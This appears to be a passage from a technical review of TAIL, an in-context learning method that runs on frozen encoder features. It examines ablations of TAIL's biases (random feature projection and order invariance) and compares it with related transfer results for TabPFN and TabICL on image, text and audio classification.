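TAIL also has strong built-in biases, and Woerner and colleagues measured the effects of two of them. One is the random scattering of features, which helped much more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Removing it lowered accuracy on film reviews with one example per class from 84.9% to 66.7%. Ordinary random projections worked about as well, so the randomness matters more than its exact form.

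The other is that TAIL ignores the order of the examples. Woerner and colleagues removed this symmetry by letting each item draw only on the items before it, as GPICL's transformer does. The next table compares average five-shot accuracy, in percent.

| Version of TAIL | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item draws on all the others | 99.2 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
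| Each item draws only on earlier ones | 98.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 |

The averages for images are higher here than in the main results, so they evidently cover a different set of tests. The version without the symmetry was almost as good on familiar images, but it scored 17 to 20 points lower on unfamiliar images and film reviews. GPICL has the same restriction, which may account for part of its failure on text and sound. So the designers' built-in bias mattered much more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, the reverse of what they say about explicit methods.

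Woerner and colleagues could reply that these symmetries only constrain how TAIL treats its inputs and labels, and that meta-training can still find a class-average rule, something like gradient descent, or a procedure nobody has thought of, whereas a prototype head can only average. This distinction is reasonable and fits their definition.

But this reply doesn't justify the general claim about strong biases. Ignoring order restricts the procedure as well as the input format, since it rules out every procedure that depends on order. Finn and Levine proved that a deep enough MAML network can represent any continuous procedure that ignores order, so in principle gradient descent rules out little more than TAIL's design does. The reply works best against rigid rules such as class averages. It also implies that a strong bias can help under shift if the bias is true of the new tasks too.

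### Similar learners on frozen features

No one seems to have published an independent replication of TAIL yet, but others have tested similar combinations of a frozen encoder and a transformer. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN to classify the features of images, text and sound, with 11 encoders and 14 datasets, including the film reviews. TabPFN had trained only on synthetic tables, so an implicit learner can transfer to such data without having trained on any.

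TabPFN's probabilities were more reliable than those of eight standard classifiers, including linear models and boosted trees. When it gave predictions a probability of 70%, for example, the share that were right was closer to 70% than with the other classifiers. It was also more accurate, but mainly with at least 50 examples per class and no more than 32 features. This advantage faded when labels were scarce, which is the situation TAIL was designed for.

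Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, took more care with the explicit classifiers. Lafrance combined TabICL, a transformer similar to TabPFN, with a small network trained on each new dataset, then compared this combination on the same features with the best of several explicit classifiers, including carefully tuned linear probes and boosted trees. Across 35 datasets, most of them images, text, sound, molecules or time series, the combination won or tied on 77%, but on 30 of the 35 its gain was close to zero.

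An earlier version of Lafrance's benchmark showed gains of 41 points on three sound datasets, but they disappeared when Lafrance added tuned boosted trees to the comparison. This is a reason for caution about TAIL's 17-point lead over the linear probe on music, especially since the prototype head came within a point of TAIL.

The performance of all these systems depends heavily on the encoder. According to *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 1.4%, compared with 1% for guessing, on small photographs from 100 classes when it received raw pixels and one example per class. With 100 examples per class, it reached 11.2%, although it could use only about half of the pixels.
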